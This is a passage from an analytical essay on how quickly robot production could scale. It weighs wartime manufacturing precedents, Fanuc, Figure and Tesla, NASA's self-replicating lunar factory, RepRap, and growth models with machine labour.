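| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4–2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, excluding rubber, which was higher, and drones, which were lower. On this basis, output of established types such as robot arms would double every 10–16 months, and output of four-legged robots every 5–8 months.

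For humanoids, they start from their forecast of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, with output doubling every nine months, which multiplies it by 2.5 each year. An acceleration of 1.4–2.2 times raises that annual multiplier to 3.5–5.5. Three years at those rates gives roughly 9–34 million humanoids a year, in line with their range of 10–30 million.

The upper-end multiplier of 5.5 looks too high. It exceeds every multiplier in the table, and the nine-month starting rate already equals the average growth of American airframe output during the war. An industry growing that fast has probably used up some of the easy ways to accelerate. The multiplier of 4.65 for rubber can describe only the period of fastest growth, since a thirtyfold rise over four years is an average annual multiplier of about 2.4.

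Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. A robot that could replace most manual labour would attract more money than any weapon, but governments would not necessarily order other industries to give its production priority.

### A billion robots from converted car factories

In January 2025 Todd made a much bolder estimate from the same wartime precedent. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg. If half of that capacity carried over to robots weighing 80 kg, the factories could make

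(90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5) / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year,

which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks possible "perhaps in under five years".

Readers objected that people would still want cars and would pay more if fewer were available. Todd answered that converting only half of the factories would still yield about half a billion robots. That is a fair reply about scale, but it took a ban on new cars to convert the industry in 1942. Without such a ban, a car maker will give up a profitable model only if it can earn more by making robots in the same plant.

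Another objection was that a kilogram of robot contains far more joints, motors and precise parts than a kilogram of car, and needs more machine time. Todd accepted a further correction of a factor of two for this. Output per square foot suggests a bigger correction. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière estimate about 0.09 humanoids for a factory run by the American robot maker Agility. At those rates, a converted car plant would make slightly fewer robots than it had made cars, even though each robot weighs a twentieth as much. Their estimate assumes output at 60% of one company's target, which is far above what the factory makes now, and better layouts could allow more robots to be made in the same space.

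| Basis of the estimate | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| Weight, all car factories | 840 million |
| Weight, half of the car factories | 420 million |
| The same, with twice the work per kilogram | 210 million |
| Floor area, all car factories | about 80 million |
| Floor area, half of the car factories | about 40 million |
| Reducers, if their output grows 10–30 times | 5–15 million |

The reducer limit is by far the lowest. It might rise faster than reducer makers expect, because car plants have gear-cutting machines and car companies' wartime forecasts of what they could convert were much too low. But a billion robots a year is about 2,000 times what today's reducer output could equip. Other parts would become scarce too. If each robot had a 2 kWh battery, a billion of them would need as much battery capacity as the world now produces in a year.

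The five-year date also requires faster growth than any wartime precedent. Going from Todd's starting point of 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means a tenfold increase every year, and Todd acknowledged in reply to a reader that the war economy had not grown that fast. The same growth would take about twelve and a half years at the nine-month doubling time of American airframes, and seven and a half years at the fastest rate in the table of demand shocks.

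Todd's five years exclude any help from advanced AI, which Todd guesses could make expansion 2–10 times faster than in the past. A 2.5-fold speed-up would shorten twelve and a half years to five. The speed-up would have to reach the toolmakers and reducer plants as well as the car factories, since in the 1940s a converted engine plant could not start until its special machinery arrived.

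## Fanuc, Figure and Tesla: factories where robots build robots

Fanuc, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots and the electronic controls for machine tools, has used robots to help make robots since the early 1980s. This has not started a take-off in more than forty years, which suggests that robot-run production is not enough to start one. The American firms Figure and Tesla have recently begun to make humanoid robots in larger numbers, and Figure plans to use some of them on its own assembly line.

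### What Fanuc's robots do

Cooper's *Brother Robot*, a May 1981 newspaper article, describes Fanuc's new $45 million plant near Mount Fuji, which had 30 robots. Staff worked eight hours a day, and for the other sixteen the machines ran by themselves while one employee watched on video cameras. Cooper's figure of 350 robots a month is probably too high, because The Christian Science Monitor reported in August 1983 that Fanuc was about to double its output to 185 a month. It must therefore have been making about 90 a month at that time.

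The first unattended work was machining, in which a robot loads metal into a machine tool and takes it out. Assembly is harder because parts have to fit together. Hartley (1983) reported in *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* that a new factory was using many robots to assemble motors. By 1987 Fanuc had a motor plant where 130 robots and 70 workers made 18,000 motors a month, according to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987). The plant had cost about a tenth as much as a conventional one and needed a tenth as many workers.

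Some of that gain came from redesigning the product. Fanuc's engineers drastically reduced the number of parts in the motors so that robots could assemble them. They also cut a motor controller from 1,070 parts to 573, and robots then assembled it in six minutes instead of the previous 90. A human assembler would also have worked faster on the simpler design, so using robots explains only part of the time saved.

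Fanuc's machines can also now run unattended for longer. Unattended night machining began in 1980, and robot cells that can run for 720 hours, or 30 days, followed in 2002, according to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). A cell is a group of machine tools with robots that load them. The main obstacle to long runs is minor stoppages, such as when a camera fails to find a part. Suppose a robot picks up 1,000 parts a day and misses one in a thousand. If every miss stops the cell, someone has to restart it daily. If the robot tries again and succeeds 99 times out of 100, the cell stops only about once every 100 days. Fanuc's largest machining factory, which opened in 2018 and has 13 such cells, handles failures this way, according to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*.

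A company profile by FANUC (2026) goes through the factories one by one. Together with the description of the Tsukuba plant, it gives a fairly clear division of labour:

| Stage | Robots and other machines | People or other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machining robot parts | Pick up raw pieces, load machine tools, remove rough edges, feed the measuring machine | Visual inspection and screw inspection |
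| Motors | Cast, press and machine parts, then assemble, test and pack the motors | Engineers deal with faults |
| Finished robots | Assemble the robots, carry them to the test area and test them | Engineers deal with faults |
| Fanuc's own machine tools | Assemble smaller units such as tool changers | Workers assemble spindles and heavy units alongside robots |
| Materials and bought parts | – | Suppliers |

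Fanuc's profile lists no factory for steel, chips, bearings or reducers, so the company presumably buys them. People also design the products, sell them and repair them in more than 100 countries.

Visitors to the factories see very few workers. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a crowd of customers turning from the machines to stare at one man with cleaning equipment. The head of Fanuc's European business told Controls, Drives & Automation (*Leading by example*, 2021) that some plants run with only a handful of people, mostly engineers who get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong. Both accounts come from company events or interviews, which would naturally feature the most automated plants.

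### Why cheaper assembly changed so little

World production of robot arms has still grown slowly. Denain and Rivière estimate that it doubles about every eight years, or grows 8–9% a year. American machine-tool output grew at almost the same rate between 1860 and 1900, with human machinists. Fanuc's output grew only slightly faster than the present world average. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports that Fanuc made about 8,000 robots a month around the time it built its 750,000th. If that was in about 2021, its output had doubled roughly every six years since 1983.

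One reason is that assembly is a small part of what a robot costs. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to make:

- Bought parts and materials cost $30,000.
- The maker's own parts workshops cost $10,000.
- Final assembly costs $5,000.
- Design, testing and sales cost $5,000.

Even if robots took over final assembly and did it for free, the cost would fall by only 10%, to $45,000, because the other 90% would remain. In the starting example for the growth formula, this saving would raise growth from 20% to about 24% a year. To bring the cost down to $25,000, the firm would also have to halve the cost of its own parts and persuade its suppliers to halve theirs.

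Real factories may spend even less on assembly workers. Denain and Rivière estimate from battery and car plants that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. At $50,000 a year each, their wages would come to $200–600 per robot. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its small factory. At the same ratio of staff to output, making 10 million robots a year would take nearly 800,000 people and cost about $4,000 per robot in wages, though a large plant should need fewer people. Either way, replacing the people who assemble robots would not make robots much cheaper. Most of the possible savings are further up the supply chain, so Fanuc's automated machining and motor plants matter more than its robot assembly line.

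### Programming costs and the limits of demand

*Models Matter* estimates that the arm is half the cost of a working system, so even free arms would only halve the user's bill. Engineers must repeat much of the remaining work, such as tooling and safety checks, for every site.

Programming limits the range of jobs that are worth automating. An early article on robots in The New York Review of Books explains that a factory making millions of identical parts usually does better with a machine built for that one task, which costs more at first but works faster. Robots suit goods made in batches, but somebody has to write a new program for each item. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

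| Method | Cost to set up for a new part | Cost per part |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $0 | $1.00 |
| Robot | $5,000 | $0.20 |
| Special-purpose machine | $400,000 | $0.05 |

The person is cheapest for runs of up to about 6,000 parts, the special-purpose machine is cheapest above about 2.6 million, and the robot is cheapest in between. If better AI cut the set-up cost to $500, the robot would be cheaper than the person from 625 parts upwards, which would make it economical for many small jobs. This is the main reason to think the next forty years of robot production could differ from the last forty. Fanuc already sells an arm that a worker can teach by moving it by hand, and says that engineers who can automate a factory are in short supply.

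Until now, most robot arms have gone to electronics and car factories, and sales have depended on how much those industries invest. In the 1980s General Motors was Fanuc's partner in an American joint venture and its most important customer there. When General Motors cut back, partly because its big automation projects had paid off poorly, Fanuc's total sales fell by 29% in a year. The joint venture laid off 220 of its 700 employees and moved its target date for reaching $1 billion in sales from 1990 to 1995. Fortune reported that sellers had often promised performance that the robots never reached on the factory floor.

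Fanuc still made a pre-tax profit of 28% of sales that year, so a lack of money did not cause the slump. More recently, over the five years to March 2025, it earned about ¥700 billion in net profit and paid out 60% of it as dividends. It spent only ¥205 billion on buildings and equipment, less than the ¥237 billion by which it wrote down its existing ones. Fanuc already makes robots with robots and could easily have paid for more factories, but it chose not to expand.

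Fanuc had tried to expand faster shortly before. It spent ¥133 billion on plants and equipment in the year to March 2019, but its sales fell 30% between 2018 and 2020, and by the year to March 2021 it had cut this spending to less than ¥19 billion. The reducer maker Leaderdrive also cut back after finishing a new plant in a weak market.

Fanuc also had plenty of robots available. Its own factories had more than 4,000 in 2021, about two weeks' output at 8,000 a month, and it had the capacity to make 11,000 a month. But the number in its factories had grown only about tenfold since 1987, when the Mount Fuji complex had just over 400. For a take-off, robot makers, parts suppliers and their customers would have to keep finding profitable work for more robots, and Fanuc did not find enough.

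Fanuc has also needed more people as it has grown. Between 2016 and 2025 its workforce grew by 60%, from 6,327 to 10,113, while its sales in yen grew by 28%. Many of the additional employees probably work in service, sales and research, since Fanuc promises to maintain its products for as long as customers use them. If so, automating the factory has moved the need for labour to other parts of the business. To grow without adding workers, a robot industry would have to automate repairs and installation as well.

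### Figure's plan for humanoids on the line

Humanoids are supposed to avoid much of the installation cost, because a machine with legs and hands could in principle walk up to a workstation designed for a person and learn the job there. The Californian firm Figure set out such a plan in March 2025 in *BotQ*, which describes a factory with a first line for up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Figure's own robots would assemble important components on the line and carry parts between stations, so the company would not have to install conveyors. Figure said humanoids would begin this work in 2025.

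Redesigning the robot probably raised Figure's output more than robot workers could have. The company's previous model, a prototype, had many parts that had to be machined from solid metal. For the new model, Figure 03, the company switched to moulding, casting and stamping, and parts that had taken more than a week to machine now take less than 20 seconds to make. The saving from moulds is an ordinary economy of scale, and a factory staffed by people would have gained just as much from it.

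In April 2026 Figure reported that it had gone from building one robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days, and had delivered more than 350 of the new model. The line has demonstrated that hourly pace, but yearly output depends on how many hours it runs. One eight-hour shift on 250 days a year would produce 2,000 robots. Running day and night all year would produce 8,760, still below the 12,000 that Figure announced. Just over 80% of the robots passed their final tests at the first attempt, so up to one in five needed further work.

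The report describes more than 150 workstations, 50 inspection points and 80 tests for each finished robot, but no humanoids doing assembly. It lists the new robots as going to research groups, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses. The automation Figure has described in detail is more conventional. One machine greases gearboxes more precisely than a person with a grease gun, and a robot tests battery cells and loads them into packs. Some humanoids may well be helping on the line, but Figure has not published their tasks, their hours or the human labour they save. Until it does, BotQ is evidence of fast growth in production by people and ordinary machines.

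### Tesla's line for a million robots a year

Tesla is planning on a much larger scale. On 21 October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the start of "early production" of the Optimus humanoid at Fremont, California. He said that Tesla had installed most of a line able to make a million robots a year, and that reaching this rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). In its written update for the quarter, Tesla called the operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). By early December Musk expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

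Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that in September Tesla was already building several hundred robots a week. That is a lot for this industry, since all humanoid makers together shipped about 850 a week in the first half of 2026. But a million a year is about 19,000 a week. Starting from 400 a week, Tesla would have to double its output about every two months to reach that rate in a year. American aircraft makers took about nine months per doubling during the Second World War.

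Parts alone make the date doubtful. Making a million humanoids a year would take twice as many reducers as the world now produces, even before counting those that other robot makers buy. Lambert's September article adds that suppliers were not keeping up, the robots' hands kept breaking and the AI could not apply what it had learned to new tasks. A month later, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the first customers would not get their robots until late 2027 because of problems with the hands, durability and AI.

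Tesla is building an even bigger plant in Texas. Zhou (2026) reported in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* that most of its steel frame was up by September, less than six months after construction began, and that Tesla eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year there. As in wartime, specialized machinery may delay production longer than the building does. A robot production line also needs a settled design. If Tesla has to redesign the hands after installing the equipment to make them, some of that equipment may become useless.

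Tesla is risking a half-empty factory, which parts suppliers have been avoiding. Its other business can pay for the unused capacity, at least for a while, and its plans may encourage suppliers to build too. But that money comes from outside robot production. Whether Optimus production could pay for its own growth will become clearer only when customers have used the robots long enough to order more.

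### How much useful work humanoids do

The best-known trial of a humanoid in a working factory was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's previous model picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture, where other robots welded them. Torka states in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the humanoid supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months in 2025.

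The number of cars overstates the robot's contribution, because loading a few parts is a tiny share of the work in a car and the plant would have built the cars anyway. BMW's announcement doesn't give the hours worked, but a rough upper limit is about 1,700, assuming the robot did this job for eight hours every weekday over ten months. At $30 an hour, that would replace about $50,000 of human labour, before subtracting the cost of any engineers who looked after the robot. This would be a respectable return on a machine of that price if the robot worked close to those hours and needed little help, but not if it worked only a few hours a day with an engineer nearby.

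There is some reason to be cautious about Figure's claims. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of Figure's robots was performing "end-to-end operations" at BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune that only one robot was operating at any given time, and that until March it had only practised outside production hours. It then began doing the same single task in live production. Ten months of work on a production line is still a considerable advance on a laboratory demonstration.

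BMW was satisfied enough to continue with another trial, in which Figure 03 robots will take unsorted components out of large containers and put them on a trolley in the order assembly workers need them. This is a better test of general ability because the parts vary more, and BMW says such sorting is common in car production. If a humanoid could learn this task without months of engineering, it could do similar work in many other plants, including those that make its parts.

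For now, most humanoids go to research and marketing rather than to such work, and Figure keeps many of its new robots to collect data for its AI. The data may make later robots more useful, but the investors who pay for collecting it expect future sales. In China, where Li finds that output exceeds proven demand, robot makers now have to show that the machines work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the volume. A robot maker can increase production for a few years with money from hopeful investors, as the sellers of industrial robots did before the slump of the 1980s.

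### Why robot makers produce their own parts

Figure designs its own motors, sensors, battery packs and electronics, and assembles its own actuators, hands and batteries. The company says humanoids lack the established supply chain that cars have, in which specialised firms deliver complete modules. Making modules in-house also lets a company change a design quickly and find out why a joint has failed. Tesla has similar reasons, since no outside firm has a long record of making hands as complex as Optimus's.

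Neither company makes all its own parts. Figure buys individual parts from outside firms, including some that need special processes such as motor winding or precise optics. It has tested parts from hundreds of suppliers to keep out faulty ones, and said in 2025 that its supply chain could grow to support 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years. Tesla has been looking at Chinese suppliers for mass production, according to Zhou. A robot maker can therefore compete with a supplier in complete joints while buying gears and bearings from it.

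This division of work brings more orders to suppliers that make single parts, and they may learn from the strict inspections how to make better parts for other customers too. Firms that hoped to sell complete joints lose business. Robot makers also end up with different joint designs, which makes it harder for one large plant to supply them all.

The reducer plant from the investment example, which has fixed costs of $40 million a year, shows how much it can cost robot makers to produce their own reducers. Suppose five robot makers each build 10,000 robots a year, with 10 reducers in each robot. If they all buy from the plant, it sells 500,000 reducers a year at a fixed cost of $80 each. If each robot maker builds its own such plant, the fixed cost rises to $400 per reducer, which adds $3,200 to the cost of a robot. A firm could reduce the difference by building a smaller plant, but it would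 lose some of the advantages of scale. If four of the five make their own reducers, the independent plant sells only 100,000 a year to the fifth, half its critical size, and loses $20 million a year.

In-house production may therefore help one robot maker start quickly but make it harder for the others to get cheap parts. A firm making a million robots a year would avoid the extra cost, because in this example it would need 10 million reducers, enough to keep many such plants busy.

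General Motors, by contrast, could not expand its own robot production fast enough to meet its needs in the 1980s, so it formed the joint venture with Fanuc. General Electric lost at least $200 million trying to become a full-range supplier of factory automation, then agreed to switch from its own machine-tool controls to Fanuc's. Both companies had far more money than Fanuc, but Fanuc could make the important components more cheaply.

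Part of Fanuc's advantage is that it makes controls and motors for itself and also sells them to machine-tool builders. This business brought in 24% of its sales in the year to March 2025, compared with 41% from robots. Fanuc can therefore spread a motor plant's fixed costs over two markets, much as nineteenth-century toolmakers did. Figure's actuators so far go only into its own robots, so a fall in demand for those robots would also leave the actuator line idle.

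## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

Fanuc can buy steel, chips and bearings from other firms because delivery on Earth is cheap, but a factory on the Moon would have a much stronger reason to make its own. In the summer of 1980, eighteen American educators and fifteen NASA engineers studied what AI and robots could do for space missions over the next 25–50 years (Freitas, 1981, *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study*). One of the four missions they proposed was a lunar factory that could build copies of itself.

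*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) published the design. Any lunar factory would eventually wear out or exhaust the nearby ore, and sending people to rebuild it would be expensive and dangerous. A factory that could build its own successors would avoid most of this work, and one small shipment could grow into a large industry.

### A 100-tonne seed

The first shipment, or "seed", would weigh 100 tonnes, very roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, and chemical plants would separate it into useful materials. Casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts, which other robots would assemble. The factory would stand on a disc of melted rock, at first 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells.

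| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Transport, assembly and repair robots, and warehouse | 6–7 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The total leaves out the electronics workshop, which is listed at 3 tonnes in the main mass table and 7 tonnes in an appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*. Estimates of the power needed are even less certain, ranging from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with 1.7 as the nominal figure.

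The team chose one year as a trial value for how long the seed would take to copy itself, rather than calculating the time. It then estimated what equipment would be needed to make 100 tonnes of parts in that year. Each working year would take two calendar years, presumably because the solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night.

If, after a first year of unpacking, every factory built one copy of itself a year, there would be 512 after ten working years. Growth would be faster if they all worked on one copy at a time. A hundred factories would then finish a copy in a hundredth of a year, and the new one could start helping immediately. The number would grow about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling, reaching about 12,000 after ten years. After 18 working years the factories would make 3.7 billion tonnes a year, close to the team's estimate of all human industrial output.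 These figures assume that no factory wears out, that thousands of sites can share the work perfectly and that no input runs short.

### How the team counted closure

The team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information, meaning that the factory must be able to make all its materials and parts, power its work and control that work. It must also make enough of each part and make them fast enough.

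Energy looked manageable because the solar roof would grow with the factory. A full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone today. Software that could run the factory and handle breakdowns was a harder problem, so the team considered having people on Earth control some or all of the work, which would mean the factory also imported instructions.

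For materials, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to get enough of each chemical element:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium but only 0.00144% copper. If a factory is 40% aluminium and 0.1% copper, each kilogram of it needs 6.3 kg of soil for the aluminium and 75 kg for the copper. If it processes only 6.3 kg of soil per kilogram of factory, it gets less than a tenth of its copper. The missing copper is only 0.09% of the factory's mass, so closure by mass would be about 99.9% even though most of the wiring was missing. The team's design avoided this problem by using aluminium wire.

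The result depended heavily on what the factory was made of:

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil per kg of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's simplified lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| American raw-material use in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| More detailed American figures, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three compositions exceeded 90% closure with only 2–14 kg of soil. The last few per cent required far more soil because they included the rare elements.

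Parts raise a different problem, because a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose the design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind adds an average of 0.8 new kinds to the list. The list grows by 800, then 640, then 512, and levels off at 5,000. If each kind added 1.1 new ones, the list would grow without limit. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

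The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* argues that four processes (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make common parts such as bolts, shafts and springs. It does not prove that the lunar factory could make all its parts, because the seed would contain about a million, of perhaps a thousand kinds, and checking them all would have taken tens of thousands of hours. Plaster moulds are accurate to about 0.1 mm over small dimensions, which is about 20 times too coarse for a reducer like Laifual's, so lasers would have to do most of the precise work.

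"Vitamin parts" such as bearings and chips are the hardest to make on site because they need very accurate machines or very pure materials, and those machines themselves contain precision parts and chips. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and bring the remaining parts from Earth.

### What 5% of imports adds up to

A 100-tonne factory that makes 95% of its own mass needs 5 tonnes of imports from Earth for every copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies need about 5,100 tonnes of imports, half of it during the last doubling. A later plan for factories in space, in *Space Solar Power Review*, assumed that 10% of each copy would come from Earth, which would double the total imports.

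At 95% closure, if rockets can deliver only 500 tonnes a year, the factories can finish at most 100 copies a year. That is enough to double a population of 100, but a population of 1,000 can grow by only 10%, and the percentage keeps falling as the population grows. If deliveries increase by 10% a year, the number of factories will eventually grow at 10% a year, however fast the robots work. Raising closure to 99% would allow 500 copies a year, but the population would reach the new limit after little more than two additional doublings.

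Closure by value can be much lower than closure by mass. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 95 tonnes of its own parts, worth $20 per kilogram, and imports 5 tonnes of chips, bearings and sensors at $2,000 per kilogram. The local parts are worth $1.9 million and the imports cost $10 million, so the factory makes 95% of itself by mass but only 16% by value.

### RepRap, a printer that printed some of its parts

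Nobody has built the lunar factory, but thousands of people have built RepRap, a much simpler machine that can make some of its own parts. It is a 3D printer that melts a plastic thread and lays it down in layers. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath, wanted people to assemble new printers from parts that existing ones had made. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the first printer made this way was working in May 2008. An existing printer had made all but one of its plastic parts, and the new printer made the last one itself.

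RepRap's closure depends on what one counts. The printer makes 48% of its own parts if nuts, bolts and washers are excluded, and 13% if they are included. At most about 1.4 kg of the second model's 7 kg, or a fifth, is printed plastic. According to RepRap's website, the figure is 70%, and future versions will print their own circuits but not their chips.

The builder has to buy the motors, electronics, steel rods, belts, bearings and metal nozzle. The designers chose parts that were cheap and available worldwide so that more people could build the machine. All the materials for the second model cost about €350.

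Printing speed was clearly not what limited the growth in the number of printers. At the speed Jones and colleagues give, a printer could make a full set of plastic parts in about 58 hours, but the number of machines doubled only about every three months, from four at the start of 2008 to roughly 4,500 two and a half years later. Even this growth rate overstates how fast the printers copied themselves, because the total includes printers with parts made by commercial machines or laser cutters.

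Bowyer compared RepRap with a moulding machine that makes 10,000 plastic combs an hour. If each printer made one comb and one copy of itself a day, after 18 days the printers would be making more combs a day than the moulding machine. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the motors that each copy needs and the people who assemble and maintain it.

Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) argues that almost no owners of 3D printers used them to make more printers, because it wasn't worth their time. A set of printed parts cost about $120 in 2012 but only $10–20 in 2016, when imported sets were common. A whole printer cost up to $500 to build, so the parts it could make for itself were by then only about 3% of the total cost. Mass-produced printers had also become cheaper than home-made copies. Hackaday's claim about owners is based on conversations rather than a survey,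 and one reader replied that he had built about a dozen printers this way. But prices had fallen so far that he no longer did it to save money.

Cheap bought parts also improved the printers. Early designs used threaded-rod frames, partly to keep the bought parts simple, but these frames were hard to adjust. Later designs used factory-made metal frames, which owners could not print, and were more accurate.

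Prusa3D still uses its own printers to make parts for new ones on a large scale. Its founder, Josef Prusa, says in Raspberry Pi's *Meet Josef Prusa, founder of Prusa3D* that more than 700 printers are used for this. The company moulds parts that it does not expect to change and prints others, so it can alter a design without paying for a new mould. It chooses between printing and moulding based on cost and convenience.

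### A machine shop one metre across

In August 2024 the engineer Carl Feynman proposed a metal box that would copy itself every five weeks, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. The box would be a metre across, weigh 50 kg and contain small machine tools and robot arms. AI in a distant data centre would control them. Freitas and Merkle describe a forerunner, a remotely operated machine shop that could copy itself, which William Bradley designed in the same year as NASA's study.

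Each copy would need 60 kg of supplies: 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including the electronics. At first, the steel would be bought as plates, rods and castings. Later, groups of boxes would build steel mills and wind turbines, and each copy would then need about a kilogram of bought parts.

Feynman started from the year or so that a machinist would need to build all the equipment in an ordinary machine shop. Working day and night would cut this to a quarter of a year, but clumsy robots would take twice as long, or half a year. Making everything one-fifth as large would then cut the time to a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

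A shop built at one-fifth scale has 1/125 of the volume and weight of the large one. Its cutting tools, if they move at the same speed, cross each part in one-fifth of the time, so the shop makes its own weight in machinery five times as fast. Feynman would therefore copy the shops at the smallest practical size and build larger machines only at the end.

Some equipment is hard to shrink. A small shop needs relatively larger motors and ovens, and Feynman guesses that a steel furnace needs to melt at least a cubic metre at a time because smaller batches lose heat too quickly. Smaller parts also need tighter tolerances, so 0.005 mm on a full-size gear becomes 0.001 mm at one-fifth scale. Small shops may also need more imports, because it takes 125 of them to match the weight of one large shop and each needs its own cameras, sensors and motor controllers.

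In Feynman's plan, the number of boxes doubles every five weeks, growing from a thousand after one year to a billion after three. Half of the billion packs of bought parts would have to arrive in the last five weeks, a rate of about 5 billion a year, which is several times the world's output of smartphones. If electronics firms could not expand that quickly, a shortage of packs would delay the growth, even though the packs make up only 2% of the boxes' supplies by weight.

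One reader objected that manufacturers use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper, so a shop restricted mainly to steel would make more expensive goods. Feynman answered that the restrictions are meant to speed up copying, and that the box only has to produce more value than it uses. This answer is reasonable if the box can copy itself in five weeks. But another reader described a company whose robot cells still needed people after more than ten years of trying to automate its machining fully. Feynman agrees that the AI is the key part, and nobody has yet shown that it can run such a shop.

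### When importing is better than complete closure

A factory that can trade doesn't need to make every part, but it has to earn enough to buy the rest. Suppose the 100-tonne factory makes 100 tonnes of goods a year, which it can sell for $20 per kilogram or use as parts for a copy. Each copy needs 95 tonnes of its own parts and 5 tonnes of imports. A fully self-sufficient factory would need extra equipment to make chips and bearings, so suppose it weighs 300 tonnes but produces no more goods. If nothing wears out and the factories share the work, the results are:

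| Source of the difficult parts | Goods sold to pay for imports | Total output needed per copy | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports at $2,000 per kg | 500 tonnes | 595 tonnes | 17% | 4.1 years |
| Imports at $400 per kg | 100 tonnes | 195 tonnes | 51% | 1.4 years |
| Imports at $100 per kg | 25 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 83% | 0.8 years |
| Made on site | none | 300 tonnes | 33% | 2.1 years |

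In this example, importing parts gives faster growth as long as they cost less than about $820 per kilogram. Transport to the Moon could easily push the price above that, which is why closure mattered so much to NASA's team. On Earth, a robot factory can usually buy a bearing for much less than it would spend making one.

The price of the factory's own goods matters just as much. If the factories sold so much that this price fell from $20 to $10 per kilogram, they would have to sell 200 tonnes of goods instead of 100 to pay for each copy's imports at $400 per kilogram, and growth would drop from 51% to 34%. A single factory can avoid this by selling to a large market and buying from suppliers with spare capacity. The world economy has no outside suppliers, so its own chip plants would have to grow along with its robots.

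## Hanson's growth model and the tasks machines cannot do

Growth theory also usually starts with an economy that has no outside suppliers. In the standard model, adding more machines eventually stops being profitable because the workforce does not grow along with output. If machines could replace workers, that limit would disappear. Economists' estimates of how fast output would then grow range from about 2.5% a year to more than 40%.

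### More machines for the same workers

In the model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published in 1956, output Y depends on capital K (machines and buildings) and on the number of workers L. A common version is

Y = B K^(1/3) L^(2/3),

where B is the level of technology. With a fixed workforce, eight times as much capital only doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Wear, however, rises in proportion to the capital.

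Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output. Each year it saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear. At first, saving adds 8.3% to the capital stock, which grows by 3.3% after wear. But output grows more slowly than capital, so saving adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock each year. Growth stops when capital is worth five years of output, since the 25% saved then only replaces what wears out. By then the capital stock has more than doubled, but output has risen by just 29%. Further growth has to come from technology that makes workers more productive.

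Now suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. A new machine no longer lacks an operator, so twice the capital produces twice the output:

Y = AK.

Here A is the yearly output per unit of capital. If owners save a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out, capital grows by sAK − dK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate,

g = sA − d.

This has the same form as the formula for a fleet of robots, with A in place of r/c. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A as the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

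In the example, A is one third, so replacing workers keeps growth from fading, but it stays at only 3.3% a year. To reach 30% a year with the same rates of saving and wear, A would have to rise to 1.4, so capital would have to produce its own value in less than nine months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to calculate the growth rate from American data. They estimated that the computing power to match one worker costs about $15,000. If the economy invested 20% of its output in such AI workers and other capital, it would grow by about 30% a year before wear. If wear were 30% a year, it would have to invest 40% to grow at the same rate after wear.

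Their estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. At $50,000 each, these would reduce growth from 30% to about 11% a year, before accounting for wear. The formula also implies that each AI worker uses only about $6,400 of other capital, while the same data imply about $390,000 for an American worker today. That may be enough for office work, but a robot that makes gears needs a gear-cutting machine. If AI workers needed as much equipment as people do, growth would be about 5.5% a year even without the cost of bodies.

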